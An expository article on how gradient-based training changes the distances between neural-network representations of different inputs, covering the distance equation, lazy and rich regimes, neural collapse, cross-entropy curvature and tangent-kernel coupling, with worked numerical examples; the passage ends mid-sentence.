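# How Gradient-Based Training Moves the Representations of Different Inputs Together or Apart

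## Representations, distances and gradient flow

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by adjustable numbers called weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on the result. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and an input's representation at a given layer is the vector of its activations there. Training changes the distance between the representations of different inputs. Two photographs of cats may start far apart and end very close together, while photographs of a cat and a dog may start close together and end far apart. Whether two representations move together or apart, how fast they move, and where they end up depend on the target outputs, the shape of the error function around those targets, the weights that the inputs share, and the initial size of those weights.

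### A network with two inputs

Choosing a layer cuts a network into an encoder, which runs from the input to that layer, and a decoder, which runs from the layer to the output. On this cut van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, built a theory of learning that treats both halves as arbitrary smooth functions. A much smaller case is enough for the definitions. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the training of networks that have one encoding matrix W₁, one decoding matrix W₂ and no nonlinearity, so that the prediction for an input x is ŷ = W₂W₁x. Give such a network two inputs, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), two hidden units and a single output. The representation of A is then simply the first column of W₁, and that of B the second. Let these be

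h(A) = (3, 4) and h(B) = (−3, 4),

and let the decoder be the row of weights v = (0.2, 0.1). The network predicts 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 for A and −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 for B. Suppose the target, the output that training demands, is 1 for both inputs, which makes them an agreeing pair.

The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. Squared error, ½(ŷ − y)², gives 0 for A and ½ · 1.2² = 0.72 for B. The average loss over the data is 0.36 here, and training lowers it.

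The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes with respect to each number that can be changed. The gradient of B's loss with respect to B's representation is (ŷ − y)v = −1.2 · (0.2, 0.1) = (−0.24, −0.12). The loss falls fastest in the opposite direction, to the right and slightly upward, and A also lies to the right.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along different directions. For B's representation, it has rows (0.04, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.01). The curvature in representation space is 0.05 along v and zero at right angles to v, because moving at right angles to v doesn't change the prediction. Differentiating with respect to the weights instead gives the curvature in parameter space. For the two decoder weights, the average loss has curvatures 9 and 16, so a loss can be steeply curved in the weights and almost flat in the representation.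 *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) uses "sharpness" to mean the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian in the weights, which is a parameter-space curvature.

Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights,

w ← w − η∇L(w),

where η is the step size or learning rate. With the loss ½w², a start at w = 1 and η = 0.1, each step multiplies w by 0.9, and ten steps leave 0.349. Let the steps shrink while their number grows in proportion, and the sequence of jumps becomes a smooth path, the gradient flow:

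dw/dt = −∇L(w).

In the example, the path is w(t) = e^(−t), which is 0.368 at t = 1, while a hundred steps of size 0.01 give 0.366. Theorists prefer the flow because they can often solve a differential equation when they can't solve the step-by-step recursion. Van Rossem and Saxe multiply the gradient by 1/τ, with τ = 1/η, so that one unit of time corresponds to one step. Real training takes steps of finite size on random portions of the data, and some of its effects on distances occur only because of this.

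### Why closeness matters

A decoder built from the usual components is continuous, so it gives nearly the same output for representations that are close together. In the small network, two predictions differ by at most the length of v, about 0.224, times the distance between the representations. The representations of A and B are 6 apart, so their predictions can differ by up to 1.34, and they differ by 1.2. At distance 0.01, predictions can differ by only about 0.002. If two inputs that close had targets 1 and −1, the network could not fit both until the decoder became far steeper or the representations moved apart.

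Closeness helps an agreeing pair. Van Rossem and Saxe use the case of A and B, which have equal targets and one prediction already correct, to explain why representations approach each other at all. Training can correct B's prediction by changing what the decoder returns at h(B) or by moving h(B) toward h(A), where the decoder already returns the right answer. Gradient descent does some of each, and the change to the encoder shortens the distance. The argument requires a decoder that is smooth over the whole gap between the two points. Their equations replace the decoder with a linear approximation around the midpoint, and they report that the equations no longer fit real networks when large initial weights put the representations far apart.

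If the distance reaches zero, the two inputs have merged, and every later layer receives the same vector for both. This matters most in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a single vector forward. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, point out that once two sequences share that vector, adding the same symbol to both gives the same next vector, so their outputs agree from then on.

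Exact zero is an idealisation. In the linearised model of that same work, the distance between an agreeing pair decays exponentially, so it becomes tiny after long training but stays positive at every finite time. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a stronger result for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models. After any finite number of gradient steps, the probability that two different prompts share a final representation is zero. The proof assumes that the starting weights come from a continuous random distribution and that the activation functions are real-analytic, a strict form of smoothness that excludes the common ReLU function because it has a kink at zero. They also compared 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions at a threshold of 10⁻⁶. The smallest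 distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last.

A gap of that size matters a great deal if the decoding method is exact enough. The same team reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, without error, from the activations that GPT-2 Small produced at each position. But the gap may barely change the output of a decoder with a moderate slope. A practical definition of merger therefore needs a threshold, which means little unless we also know how large the activations are.

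### The shrinkage trap

Euclidean distance, the length of the difference h(A) − h(B), is the default measure, and it has a flaw that misleads easily. To see it, add two more inputs, C and D, with target −1 and representations (3, −4) and (−3, −4). There are now two classes, A with B and C with D. Three other measures are in common use:

- The cosine is the inner product of two representations divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.
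- The relative distance is the Euclidean distance divided by a typical norm, for instance the average length of the representations in that layer.
- The variance ratio divides the within-class variance (the mean squared distance of representations from their own class mean) by the between-class variance (the mean squared distance of the class means from the overall mean). It is the quantity that falls toward zero in neural collapse, the late stage of classifier training in which each class shrinks to a point.

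The four vectors could shrink in two ways. In the first, every activation shrinks to a tenth of its size. In the second, only the horizontal coordinate does, so the vectors within each class move closer together while the classes stay where they were.

| State of the four vectors | Distance A to B | Cosine of A and B | Relative distance | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, (±3, ±4) | 6 | 0.28 | 1.2 | 0.56 |
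| Everything shrinks, (±0.3, ±0.4) | 0.6 | 0.28 | 1.2 | 0.56 |
| Classes close up, (±0.3, ±4) | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.006 |

The Euclidean distance falls from 6 to 0.6 in both cases. Uniform shrinking does not merge the representations, however, because a decoder with weights ten times as large recovers every prediction exactly. Weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls all weights toward zero, can shrink a whole layer's activations in this way. Falling raw distances are therefore weak evidence of merger unless a scale-free measure also falls.

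An increase in distance can also mislead. In Phi-4-mini-instruct, a small language model from Microsoft, Nikolaou and colleagues measured a smallest distance between prompts of 0.014 after the first layer and 9.020 after the last. Because these are raw distances, the increase could mean that the prompts spread out or only that their vectors grew longer. The difference doesn't matter in a search for exact collisions, but a claim that depth separates prompts would depend on it.

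Cosine and relative distance don't depend on scale, but they can change when the same vector is added to every representation. Adding (0, 100) to all four starting representations raises the cosine of A and B from 0.28 to 0.998 and lowers their relative distance from 1.2 to about 0.06, even though the distance between every pair stays the same and a constant added to the output can cancel the shift. Subtracting the average representation before measuring removes the problem. The variance ratio stays at 0.56 because it is already computed relative to means. However, it needs class labels and averages over many inputs, so a single pair can merge without noticeably changing it.

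### Rich and lazy training

Scaling the encoder down tenfold and the decoder up tenfold leaves the network's predictions unchanged but changes how training moves the representations. Suppose all the weights follow gradient flow on the earlier example with inputs A and B. With the original weights, h(B) starts to move at a velocity of (0.12, 0.06), which closes the gap of 6 at a rate of 2% per unit of time. The decoder corrects the error long before the encoder has changed much, so the final distance is 5.99. With the small encoder and large decoder, the initial velocity is (1.2, 0.6) and the gap is only 0.6, so it closes at a rate of 200%. The final distance is a little under 0.3, less than half of what it was, even though both networks started as the same function and learned the same task.

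Researchers call training lazy when representations stay close to their initial arrangement, and rich when the task reshapes them. The first term comes from Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, who defined it slightly differently: training is lazy if the network behaves throughout like its linearisation, the straight-line approximation of its output as a function of the weights around their initial values. For squared error they gave a sufficient condition. Write f for the network's outputs on the data as a function of its weights, y* for the targets and w₀ for the initial weights. Training is lazy if

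κ = ‖f(w₀) − y*‖ · ‖D²f(w₀)‖ / ‖Df(w₀)‖²

is much smaller than 1, where Df and D²f are the first and second derivatives with respect to the weights. Multiplying the output by a factor α divides κ by about α, provided the initial output stays bounded. Almost any model will therefore train lazily if one scales it up enough. The two definitions usually agree, but not always. The network with the small encoder stays close to its linearisation, because its decoder changes little, and its representations move all the same. For distances between inputs, the movement of the representations is what counts.

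Chizat and colleagues show this contrast in an experiment that Simon and colleagues repeat. A network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate a "teacher" network with three. When the output multiplier is 0.1, the weights grow and gather around the teacher's three directions. When it is 30, the weights hardly move, although the loss falls in both cases. Chizat and colleagues also found that convolutional image classifiers performed worse when pushed into the lazy regime, so lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of such networks. The regime also affects how networks handle new inputs. In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025), networks learned an exclusive-or task with one patch of the input space held out, and only the networks in the rich regime gave correct outputs inside that patch.

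Small initial weights favour the rich regime. Dominé and colleagues stress that the relative size of the layers matters as well as the absolute size, as the tenfold exchange between encoder and decoder illustrates. They treat the regimes as two ends of a continuum, and *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) identifies tasks on which intermediate regimes generalise best. The final distance depends on the initial scale through a separate formula, which requires the joint dynamics of the encoder and decoder.

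### Two inputs or two networks

Many researchers have studied whether two networks have similar representations. Whether one network has moved the representations of two inputs together is a different question, though both start from the same table of numbers. For one network, Dominé and colleagues collect the inner products of all pairs of representations in a representational similarity matrix K. The squared distance between the representations of inputs i and j is then Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. For A and B at the start, this gives 25 + 25 − 2 · 7 = 36, so the distance is 6.

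To compare two networks one computes such a matrix for each and asks how well they match. Kernel alignment, one of the measures in Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*, does so after centring the representations on their mean:

C(K₁, K₂) = Tr(K₁K₂) / √(Tr(K₁K₁) · Tr(K₂K₂)),

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The result is 1 whenever one matrix is a multiple of the other. A network and its tenfold-shrunk copy thus count as perfectly similar, although every distance differs by a factor of ten. And a high alignment between two trained networks leaves open whether training brought any pair of inputs together in either, because both may have inherited the same arrangement from the data.

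The formula gives information about movement when both matrices come from the same network. Alleman and colleagues use it this way to compare a hidden layer with the network's inputs and with its target labels. For the four vectors in the table, the alignment with the labels is 0.87 at the start, still 0.87 after all four have shrunk, and 1.00 to two decimals once the vectors in each class have moved together.

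## How a shared optimum and the curvature of the loss change a distance

The distance between two representations is easiest to follow when the decoder is fixed and training moves each representation directly, as a vector of free numbers, instead of through the encoder's weights. Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, proposed a model of this kind to explain neural collapse. It is called the unconstrained features model, where "features" means last-layer representations. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review, describes the simplification as disconnecting the last hidden layer from the layers before it. Mixon and colleagues also trained the decoder. When the decoder is fixed, each representation follows its own loss function, and the distance between two of them obeys a short equation.

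### The distance equation

Write L₁ for the loss of the first input as a function of its representation h₁, and L₂ for that of the second. Under gradient flow,

dh₁/dt = −∇L₁(h₁) and dh₂/dt = −∇L₂(h₂).

Let D = h₂ − h₁. The derivative of ½‖D‖² is D · dD/dt, so

d/dt ½‖D‖² = −D · (∇L₂(h₂) − ∇L₁(h₁)).

Only the difference between the two gradients affects the distance between the representations, and only through its component along the line that joins them. If both gradients are large but equal, the representations move together and the distance between them stays constant.

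For quadratic losses the right-hand side splits into two parts with separate meanings. Let Lᵢ(h) = ½(h − hᵢ*)ᵀHᵢ(h − hᵢ*), with optimum hᵢ* and Hessian Hᵢ, so that the gradient is Hᵢ(h − hᵢ*). Write D* = h₂* − h₁* for the difference between the optima, H̄ = ½(H₁ + H₂) for the mean Hessian, and m for the mean displacement of the pair from its optima. The displacement of the first representation is then m − ½(D − D*), and that of the second is m + ½(D − D*). Substituting both gives

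d/dt ½‖D‖² = −D · H̄(D − D*) − D · (H₂ − H₁)m.

The first part, the optimum term, acts like a spring whose rest position is D*. If both curvatures are 1 and the optima lie 2 apart, a pair that starts 0.2 apart, in the same order as its optima, spreads out to 2, while a pair that starts 6 apart closes to 2. The representations of inputs with different optima can therefore move closer together. If the optima coincide, D* is zero, and this term never increases the distance as long as no curvature is negative.

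The second part, the curvature term, is present only if the two losses differ in curvature and the pair as a whole has not yet reached its optima. The representation whose loss has higher curvature approaches its optimum faster, which can open a gap between the two representations even when they share an optimum.

### One convex loss for both inputs

An agreeing pair has one target and one decoder. If both inputs are equally common in the data, L₁ and L₂ are the same function L. Suppose L is convex, which means that its curvature is nowhere negative. The change in the gradient from h₁ to h₂ is the Hessian, averaged over the straight line between them, times D. Hence

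D · (∇L(h₂) − ∇L(h₁)) = ∫₀¹ D · ∇²L(h₁ + sD) D ds ≥ 0,

and the distance never grows, wherever the two start. Chewi (2026), in *Lectures on Optimization*, proves the quantitative version. If the curvature is at least α in every direction and at every point, the distance at time t is at most e^(−αt) times the initial distance. For L = ½h² and starts at 1.2 and 1.0, it is exactly 0.2e^(−t). A positive α goes by the name of strong convexity, and *Sampling as optimization in the space of measures* (2018) describes it as the weakest condition needed for two solutions of a gradient flow to approach each other exponentially. With α = 0, the theorem excludes growth and guarantees nothing more.

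This result holds even if the curvature at h₁ differs greatly from the curvature at h₂, because both are curvatures of the same loss function. The distance can grow only if the two representations have different loss functions or the loss has a region of negative curvature.

### One optimum, two curvatures

In a one-dimensional example, both inputs have their optimum at 0, their representations start at 1.2 and 1.0, and their curvatures are 1 and 4. The representations follow 1.2e^(−t) and e^(−4t). At the start, D = −0.2, H̄ = 2.5 and m = 1.1, so the optimum term contributes −0.1 and the curvature term +0.66. The distance initially grows at a speed of 2.8. It rises from 0.2 to about 0.60 at t = 0.40, falls back through 0.2 at about t = 1.79, and then goes to 0. With the same curvatures, two representations that both start at 1 also separate, and the distance between them reaches 0.47 before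 going to 0.

A researcher who measured this pair at t = 0.4 would see two agreeing inputs moving apart and might conclude that the network was learning to distinguish them. The relative distance would be misleading for longer. It rises from 0.18 to 1.2 when the raw distance peaks, then approaches 2, its largest possible value, because the slower representation becomes many times larger than the faster one as both approach 0. This happens only because the optimum is at the origin. With the optimum at 10 and everything else the same, both the raw and the relative distance end at 0.

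For convex losses that aren't quadratic, we get a bound instead of the exact split. Adding and subtracting ∇L₂(h₁) in the distance equation shows that ‖D‖ can grow no faster than the difference between the two gradients at a single point, ‖∇L₂(h₁) − ∇L₁(h₁)‖. In the example, the bound is 3.6 and the actual speed is 2.8. *Generalization in Supervised Learning Through Riemannian Contraction* (2022) uses the same reasoning for the weights of a model trained separately on two data sets that differ in one example. The shared part of the flow can't push the two sets of weights apart, and the differing example adds a disturbance that shrinks as the data set grows.

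### Frequency as curvature

The simplest way for agreeing inputs to have different curvatures is to occur at different frequencies. Training minimises an average loss, to which an input with frequency π and loss L contributes πL. Multiplying a loss by π does not move its optima, but it multiplies the gradient and all the curvatures by π, so a free vector follows the same path at π times the speed. The curvatures 1 and 4 above describe two agreeing inputs, one of which occurs four times as often as the other.

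*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses this model to explain why training is slow on rare words. Each class k has its own variable with loss ½w², weighted by the class's frequency πₖ. After t steps of gradient descent with step size α, the variable has been multiplied by (1 − απₖ)ᵗ. Raising the step size doesn't solve the slow training on rare classes, because the most frequent class becomes unstable first. In the paper's experiments with GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia text, plain stochastic gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest words, whereas Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, made progress on all of them.

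The frequency that matters for distances is that of the individual input, not its class. In a set of photographs, each picture usually occurs once, even if its class is rare, so with a fixed decoder every free vector carries the same weight. Kunstner and colleagues note a matching exception to their own result. If the inputs are nearly at right angles to one another, gradient descent learns each example independently and fits rare and common classes equally fast. In language, however, short contexts and single words recur at very unequal rates. The embedding, which is the vector a language model looks up for each word or word fragment, is also a true free vector because it has its own weights. *TIDE* (2026) compares a fragment that occurs once with one that occurs about a million times, and estimates that the rare fragment accumulates at most 10⁻⁵ as much squared gradient as the common one.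 This figure isn't a measurement; it follows from the difference in frequency and an assumed tenfold range in the size of individual gradients.

Class frequency matters once the decoder also learns. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. The network distinguished the two large classes from each other by step 40, large from small by step 150, and the two small classes from each other only at step 183. When the rare classes were given more weight in the loss, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. Zhao and Thrampoulidis reproduced the delay in a model with free vectors and a trainable linear decoder under squared error, where the weighted and unweighted versions reached the same final outputs. *The Exploration of Neural Collapse under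 Imbalanced Data* (2024) reports a compatible result for same-class distances. At the optimum of a free-vector model, the representations of a class coincide with their mean even when the classes differ in size.

### Flat directions

In the small network with inputs A and B, we now freeze the decoder at v = (0.2, 0.1). The encoder has a separate column of weights for each input, so h(A) and h(B) are already free vectors. Both inputs have the same convex loss, ½(v · h − 1)², so they share their optima, which are all the points on the line v · h = 1.

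A is on that line at (3, 4) and stays there. B starts at (−3, 4) and moves along v until its prediction is right, at (1.8, 6.4). The distance falls from 6 to 2.68, because the part of D along v decays as e^(−0.05t) while the part perpendicular to v, which has length 2.68, doesn't change. With a trainable decoder, the final distance was 5.99.

Two representations that share a set of optima therefore need not merge, and a training loss that goes to zero is not evidence that they have. The loss in this example meets the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared gradient norm to be at least 2α times the excess loss. Chewi shows that the loss then falls exponentially, here at a rate of 0.1, which is twice the rate at which the distance along v shrinks. The condition does not determine where on the line a representation will stop.

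Last layers usually have flat directions. For a linear decoder W with 10 outputs and 512 hidden units, the gradient with respect to the representation h is Wᵀ(Wh − y). This is always a combination of the ten rows of W, so at least 502 directions receive no gradient. A penalty ½λ‖h‖² on the representations would add a curvature of λ in every direction and leave a single optimum, so the pair would merge, however slowly.

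Mixon and colleagues found a related effect early in training, with a decoder that learns. For small weights, they replaced the flow with a simpler one that they solved exactly. In the simpler flow, differences between representations of the same class stay constant, while a component shared by all members of the class grows exponentially. Same-class inputs come to look alike because the shared component outgrows these differences. In their simulations, with three classes of three examples each and 15 hidden units, the constant differences account for 90 of the 180 dimensions in which the decoder and representations can move. The simulations came closer to complete collapse when the starting values were smaller.

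### Negative curvature

The loss L(h) = (h² − 1)²/4 is, up to a constant factor, the squared error of a decoder that outputs h² when the target is 1. The representations 1 and −1 both produce the target exactly. Suppose two agreeing inputs, with the same target, decoder and loss, start at 0.1 and −0.1. Near zero the curvature is close to −1, so each representation moves away from zero at a speed roughly proportional to its distance from zero. The gap between them reaches 1 at about t = 1.75. Training ends with one at 1 and the other at −1, a gap of 2, which is ten times the initial gap.

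Two inputs that start on the same side of zero move apart before they converge. If they start at 0.1 and 0.2, the distance between them rises from 0.1 to about 0.27, then falls to 0.

Negative curvature has a specific origin. For a decoder with outputs zₖ(h), the chain rule splits the Hessian of the loss into

∇²L = Jᵀ(∇²ℓ)J + Σₖ (∂ℓ/∂zₖ) ∇²zₖ,

where ℓ is the loss as a function of the outputs and J holds the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to h. The first part is never negative for squared error or for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The second is the output error times the bending of the decoder. In the example the two parts are 2h² and h² − 1. A linear decoder doesn't bend, so negative curvature can't occur in its representation space as long as it stays fixed. With a nonlinear decoder it can occur while the output is still wrong, and it disappears as the error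 goes to zero. Agreeing inputs are thus most at risk of being driven apart early in training, before the network fits them.

When a linear decoder is trained along with the representations, the loss again has negative curvature in their joint space. In *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2021) prove that when the representations are free vectors trained with cross-entropy, the only stationary directions without negative curvature are the fully collapsed ones.

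### Cross-entropy

Under cross-entropy, the decoder outputs one number per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities pₖ = e^(zₖ)/Σⱼe^(zⱼ). The loss is −log p_c, where c is the correct class. Let y be the vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. With a linear last layer, z = Wh, the gradient and the Hessian in representation space are

∇L = Wᵀ(p − y) and ∇²L = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W.

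*Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the gradient as a pull and a push. The pull, (1 − p_c)w_c, moves a representation toward the vector of its own class, where wₖ is the k-th row of W. The push, −Σpₖwₖ over the other classes, moves it away from their vectors. The matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ is a covariance matrix, so it has no negative eigenvalues. The loss is therefore convex in h, so the distance between two equally common inputs of one class can't grow under a fixed W.

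How fast the distance shrinks depends on the curvature, which in turn depends on the network's confidence. *DLCFT* (2022) shows that every entry of the logit Hessian goes to zero as the probability of the correct class, p_c, approaches 1. Tang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Quadratic Loss*, bound the largest eigenvalue by 2(1 − p_c). For two classes with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, the bound is 0.02 and the true value is 0.0198. Real networks can be much more confident than this. At one loss minimum of a transformer trained on modular division, Tang and colleagues found the correct logit ahead of the wrong ones by about 17 on a loss-weighted average, and a lead of 17 makes a wrong answer about 4 × 10⁻⁸ times as probable as the right one. For the weights of a last layer on top of a frozen representation, *From Task Mixtures to Specialized Experts* (2026) derives a lower bound on the curvature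 that falls exponentially as the range of the logits widens.

With hard labels, which give the correct class a target probability of exactly 1, the loss has no finite optimum. Any finite logits leave some probability on the wrong classes, so increasing the correct class's logit lead over the others always lowers the loss. But in a two-class problem with soft target probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is lowest when the more likely class's logit leads by ln 9, about 2.2, and its curvature with respect to that lead is 0.09 there.

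A one-dimensional example shows how the lack of a finite optimum affects distances. Let h be the correct logit minus a single competing logit, so that L = log(1 + e^(−h)). Under gradient flow, dh/dt = 1/(1 + e^h), so h + e^h = t + constant, and h grows roughly like ln t. The table shows how h changes for two inputs with the same hard label that start at h = 0 and h = 1, first when they are equally common and then when the second is four times as common.

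| Time | Distance, equal frequencies | Distance, second input four times as common | Curvature at the first input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 1.51 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.027 | 1.42 | 0.010 |
| 1000 | 0.0027 | 1.39 | 0.0010 |

At equal frequencies, the distance shrinks to zero in proportion to 1/t, because the curvature that closes the gap fades at the same rate. At unequal frequencies, the common input trains four times as fast, so the distance approaches ln(4t) − ln t = ln 4, or about 1.39, whatever the starting points. Unequal curvature therefore sets the final distance here, whereas in the quadratic case it only delayed the merger. Both vectors keep growing, however, so the relative distance still falls toward zero, but very slowly, in proportion to 1/ln t.

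Theorists restore a finite optimum by limiting the length of the representations. Yang and colleagues use a fixed decoder whose class vectors have equal lengths and equal angles between them. They prove that every input's best representation then points along its class vector and has the maximum permitted length, however few examples its class has. The limit also removes the flat directions, because a sideways component leaves less length along the class vector, where it would lower the loss more. Ji and colleagues set no limit and train the decoder too. Once the loss is low enough that the model separates every example, the representations and decoder both grow without bound, and only their directions can settle.

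*Neural Collapse Dynamics* (Rupa, 2026) reports a result that fits this account. Under cross-entropy alone, an image classifier reached 100% training accuracy by epoch 10, but its variance ratio stayed above 0.076 through 600 epochs, with representations about ten times as long as in the collapsed state. In runs that switched to squared error after 200 epochs, the ratio fell below 0.01 in the deeper ReLU networks. Fading curvature would produce such a stall, but the decreasing learning rate might too, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

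### What free vectors leave out

The usual defence of the model is that large networks are flexible. Zhao and Thrampoulidis argue that such a network can place its representations wherever the training loss is lowest, so the loss matters more than the architecture. This argument supports the model's predictions about where representations can end up much more than its predictions about the paths they take or how fast they move. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) also supports the predicted end state without relying on the model, because it proves that same-class representations collapse under gradient flow in a very wide network with an actual encoder.

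The model of Mixon and colleagues leaves out the inputs. Two nearly identical photographs start close together in a network, whereas free vectors can start anywhere. An input outside the training set has no free vector, and Mixon and colleagues grant that their model has "no hope of generalizing" to a test set. It therefore can't explain why the representation of a new cat photograph lands near those of the cat photographs in the training set.

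A fixed decoder is a further restriction, and it is hard to remove without reintroducing the weights. Van Rossem and Saxe considered letting the encoder and decoder evolve directly as functions, without reference to the weights. The motion of the representations then depends on the slope of the decoder, and how that slope changes depends on how the decoder's weights produce it. They use a linear approximation because of this dependence.

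The largest omission is that training moves h(B) by changing encoder weights, which also compute the representations of other inputs. In the flat example, A stayed at (3, 4) because the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) share no encoder weights. If B's input were (0.8, 0.6) instead, correcting B's prediction would also move A, even though A's own loss was already zero.

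## How shared weights make inputs move each other

Because inputs share encoder weights, a training step that corrects one input's representation also moves the representations of others. The chain rule gives the size and direction of each movement.

### The coupling equation

Let hᵢ be the representation of input i, θ the list of encoder weights, and Jᵢ the Jacobian, which is the matrix of derivatives of hᵢ with respect to θ. Write gⱼ for the gradient of input j's loss with respect to its own representation. With an average loss over n inputs, gradient flow changes the weights at the rate dθ/dt = −(1/n) Σⱼ Jⱼᵀgⱼ. Representation i then moves at Jᵢ dθ/dt, so

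dhᵢ/dt = −(1/n) Σⱼ Kᵢⱼgⱼ, with Kᵢⱼ = JᵢJⱼᵀ.

K is the encoder's tangent kernel. If its entries for different inputs are zero and each Kᵢᵢ is the identity matrix, the equation reduces to the one for free vectors. It also holds while the decoder learns, because gⱼ depends only on the decoder's current state. *Gradient flow in parameter space is equivalent to linear interpolation* (Chen and Muñoz Ewald, 2024) derives the same equation for a network's outputs.

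For the difference D = h₂ − h₁ it gives

d/dt ½‖D‖² = −(1/n) D · Σⱼ (K₂ⱼ − K₁ⱼ)gⱼ.

A third input can therefore change the distance between two others, but only if its kernel entries with them differ. Suppose both members of a pair have zero gradient because neither has any error left to correct, and the third input's kernel entries with them are 0.9 and 0.1 times the identity. The third input then moves the first member nine times as fast as the second.

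Coupling changes the paths that representations take more readily than it changes where they stop. Whether it changes where they stop depends on the matrix formed by stacking the Jacobians of all inputs. If its rows are linearly independent, which requires at least as many weights as activations, the weights can stop only where every gⱼ is zero, and free vectors stop at the same places. If the rows are dependent, nonzero gradients can cancel, so the weights can also stop where free vectors would keep moving. For example, a linear encoder with two-dimensional inputs always maps (0.6, 0.8) to 0.6h(A) + 0.8h(B), where A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), so these three inputs can't all reach optima of their own.

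Chen and Muñoz Ewald also construct a modified training rule under which the outputs move as free vectors. They show that one can deform this rule continuously into ordinary gradient flow without changing the set of stopping points. As long as the rank condition holds, this supports the free-vector model's end states, but not the paths the outputs take to reach them. Where the optima form a line, the two rules may stop at different points on it.

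### Similar inputs separate slowly

For a linear encoder, h = Wx, the kernel is the inner product of the inputs times the identity: Kᵢⱼ = (xᵢ · xⱼ)I. Take two inputs of length 1 whose cosine is c. The coupling equation gives

dh₁/dt = −½(g₁ + cg₂) and dh₂/dt = −½(cg₁ + g₂),

and subtracting and adding these yields

dD/dt = −((1 − c)/2)(g₂ − g₁) and d(h₁ + h₂)/dt = −((1 + c)/2)(g₁ + g₂).

At c = 0.9, the difference vector moves one-tenth as fast as it would for orthogonal inputs with the same gradients, while the sum moves 1.9 times as fast. The slowdown applies whether the representations are moving together or apart, so training takes a long time to separate two nearly identical photographs with different labels, or to close any remaining gap between two with the same label.

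In the example with the frozen decoder v = (0.2, 0.1), correcting B's prediction can temporarily push A's prediction away from its target. Suppose B's input is (0.8, 0.6), which has cosine 0.8 with A's, and the initial representations are still (3, 4) and (−3, 4). At first, h(B) moves at (0.12, 0.06) and h(A) moves at 80% of that velocity. The gap between them initially closes at 0.4% per unit of time, compared with 2% for orthogonal inputs. A's prediction starts at its target of 1, climbs to about 1.41 at t = 55, and then returns to 1. The final distance between the representations is 2.68, the same as with free vectors.

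A second layer in the encoder adds another route. If h = UVᵀx, then

Kᵢⱼ = (xᵢ · xⱼ)UUᵀ + (Vᵀxᵢ · Vᵀxⱼ)I.

The second term couples two inputs whenever their hidden-layer vectors overlap, even if the inputs themselves are orthogonal. It also changes during training because U and V change.

### When the representations are enough

Even when K depends on the weights, we can sometimes predict how the representations move without tracking the weights. For example, an encoder whose representation is the product of two weights, z = uv, has the kernel u² + v². The settings u = v = 1 and u = 2, v = 0.5 both give z = 1, but their kernels are 2 and 4.25, so the same loss gradient with respect to z moves the second representation more than twice as fast. However, gradient flow keeps the imbalance δ = u² − v² constant under any loss. Since (u² + v²)² = δ² + 4z², the kernel is always √(δ² + 4z²), which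 we can compute throughout training from the current z and the initial δ.

Tao (2026), in *When Parameter Gradient Flows Close in Representation Space*, asks how far this extends. Tao calls the motion from a given start closed if a single function of the representations gives the whole kernel along the path of every smooth loss. The motion of a linear encoder with one weight matrix is always closed, because its kernel is constant. The main theorem concerns products of two matrices, Z = UVᵀ. The columns of Z are the representations that a two-layer linear encoder produces for orthogonal unit inputs. If the hidden layer is wider than both dimensions of Z, and U and V each have full row rank, the motion is closed only from starts with a special balance between U and V. From those starts, the kernel follows a matrix version of the square-root formula. A start drawn from a continuous random distribution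 has that balance with probability zero, unless Z is a single number.

Without closure, two runs from the same initial weights can reach identical representations by different paths and then respond differently to the same gradient. The difference may be tiny. In one of Tao's examples, three weights x, y and z produce the representation (x, y + x²z), and training on either of two quadratic losses with the same Hessian moves it from the origin to the same point (a, 0). The kernels at that point differ between the two runs by an amount whose leading term is proportional to a⁵. The theorem covers only exact closure for all losses at once, so it does not rule out a good approximation or a closed description under one particular loss.

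For the two-layer linear encoder, tracking UUᵀ and VVᵀ along with Z is an exact remedy, because the three matrices determine one another's motion. VVᵀ contains the coupling between different inputs. For deeper nonlinear encoders, theories of distance usually use an approximate kernel instead. The classification calls for some caution because Tao discloses that AI tools helped to develop the arguments and that the checks "do not constitute verification by human experts". A reader can confirm the formulas for z = uv by hand in a few lines.

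### What a fixed kernel implies

In the lazy regime the tangent kernel of the network's outputs stays close to its initial value. For the network ŷ = v · Wx, with v and W both trainable, that kernel is

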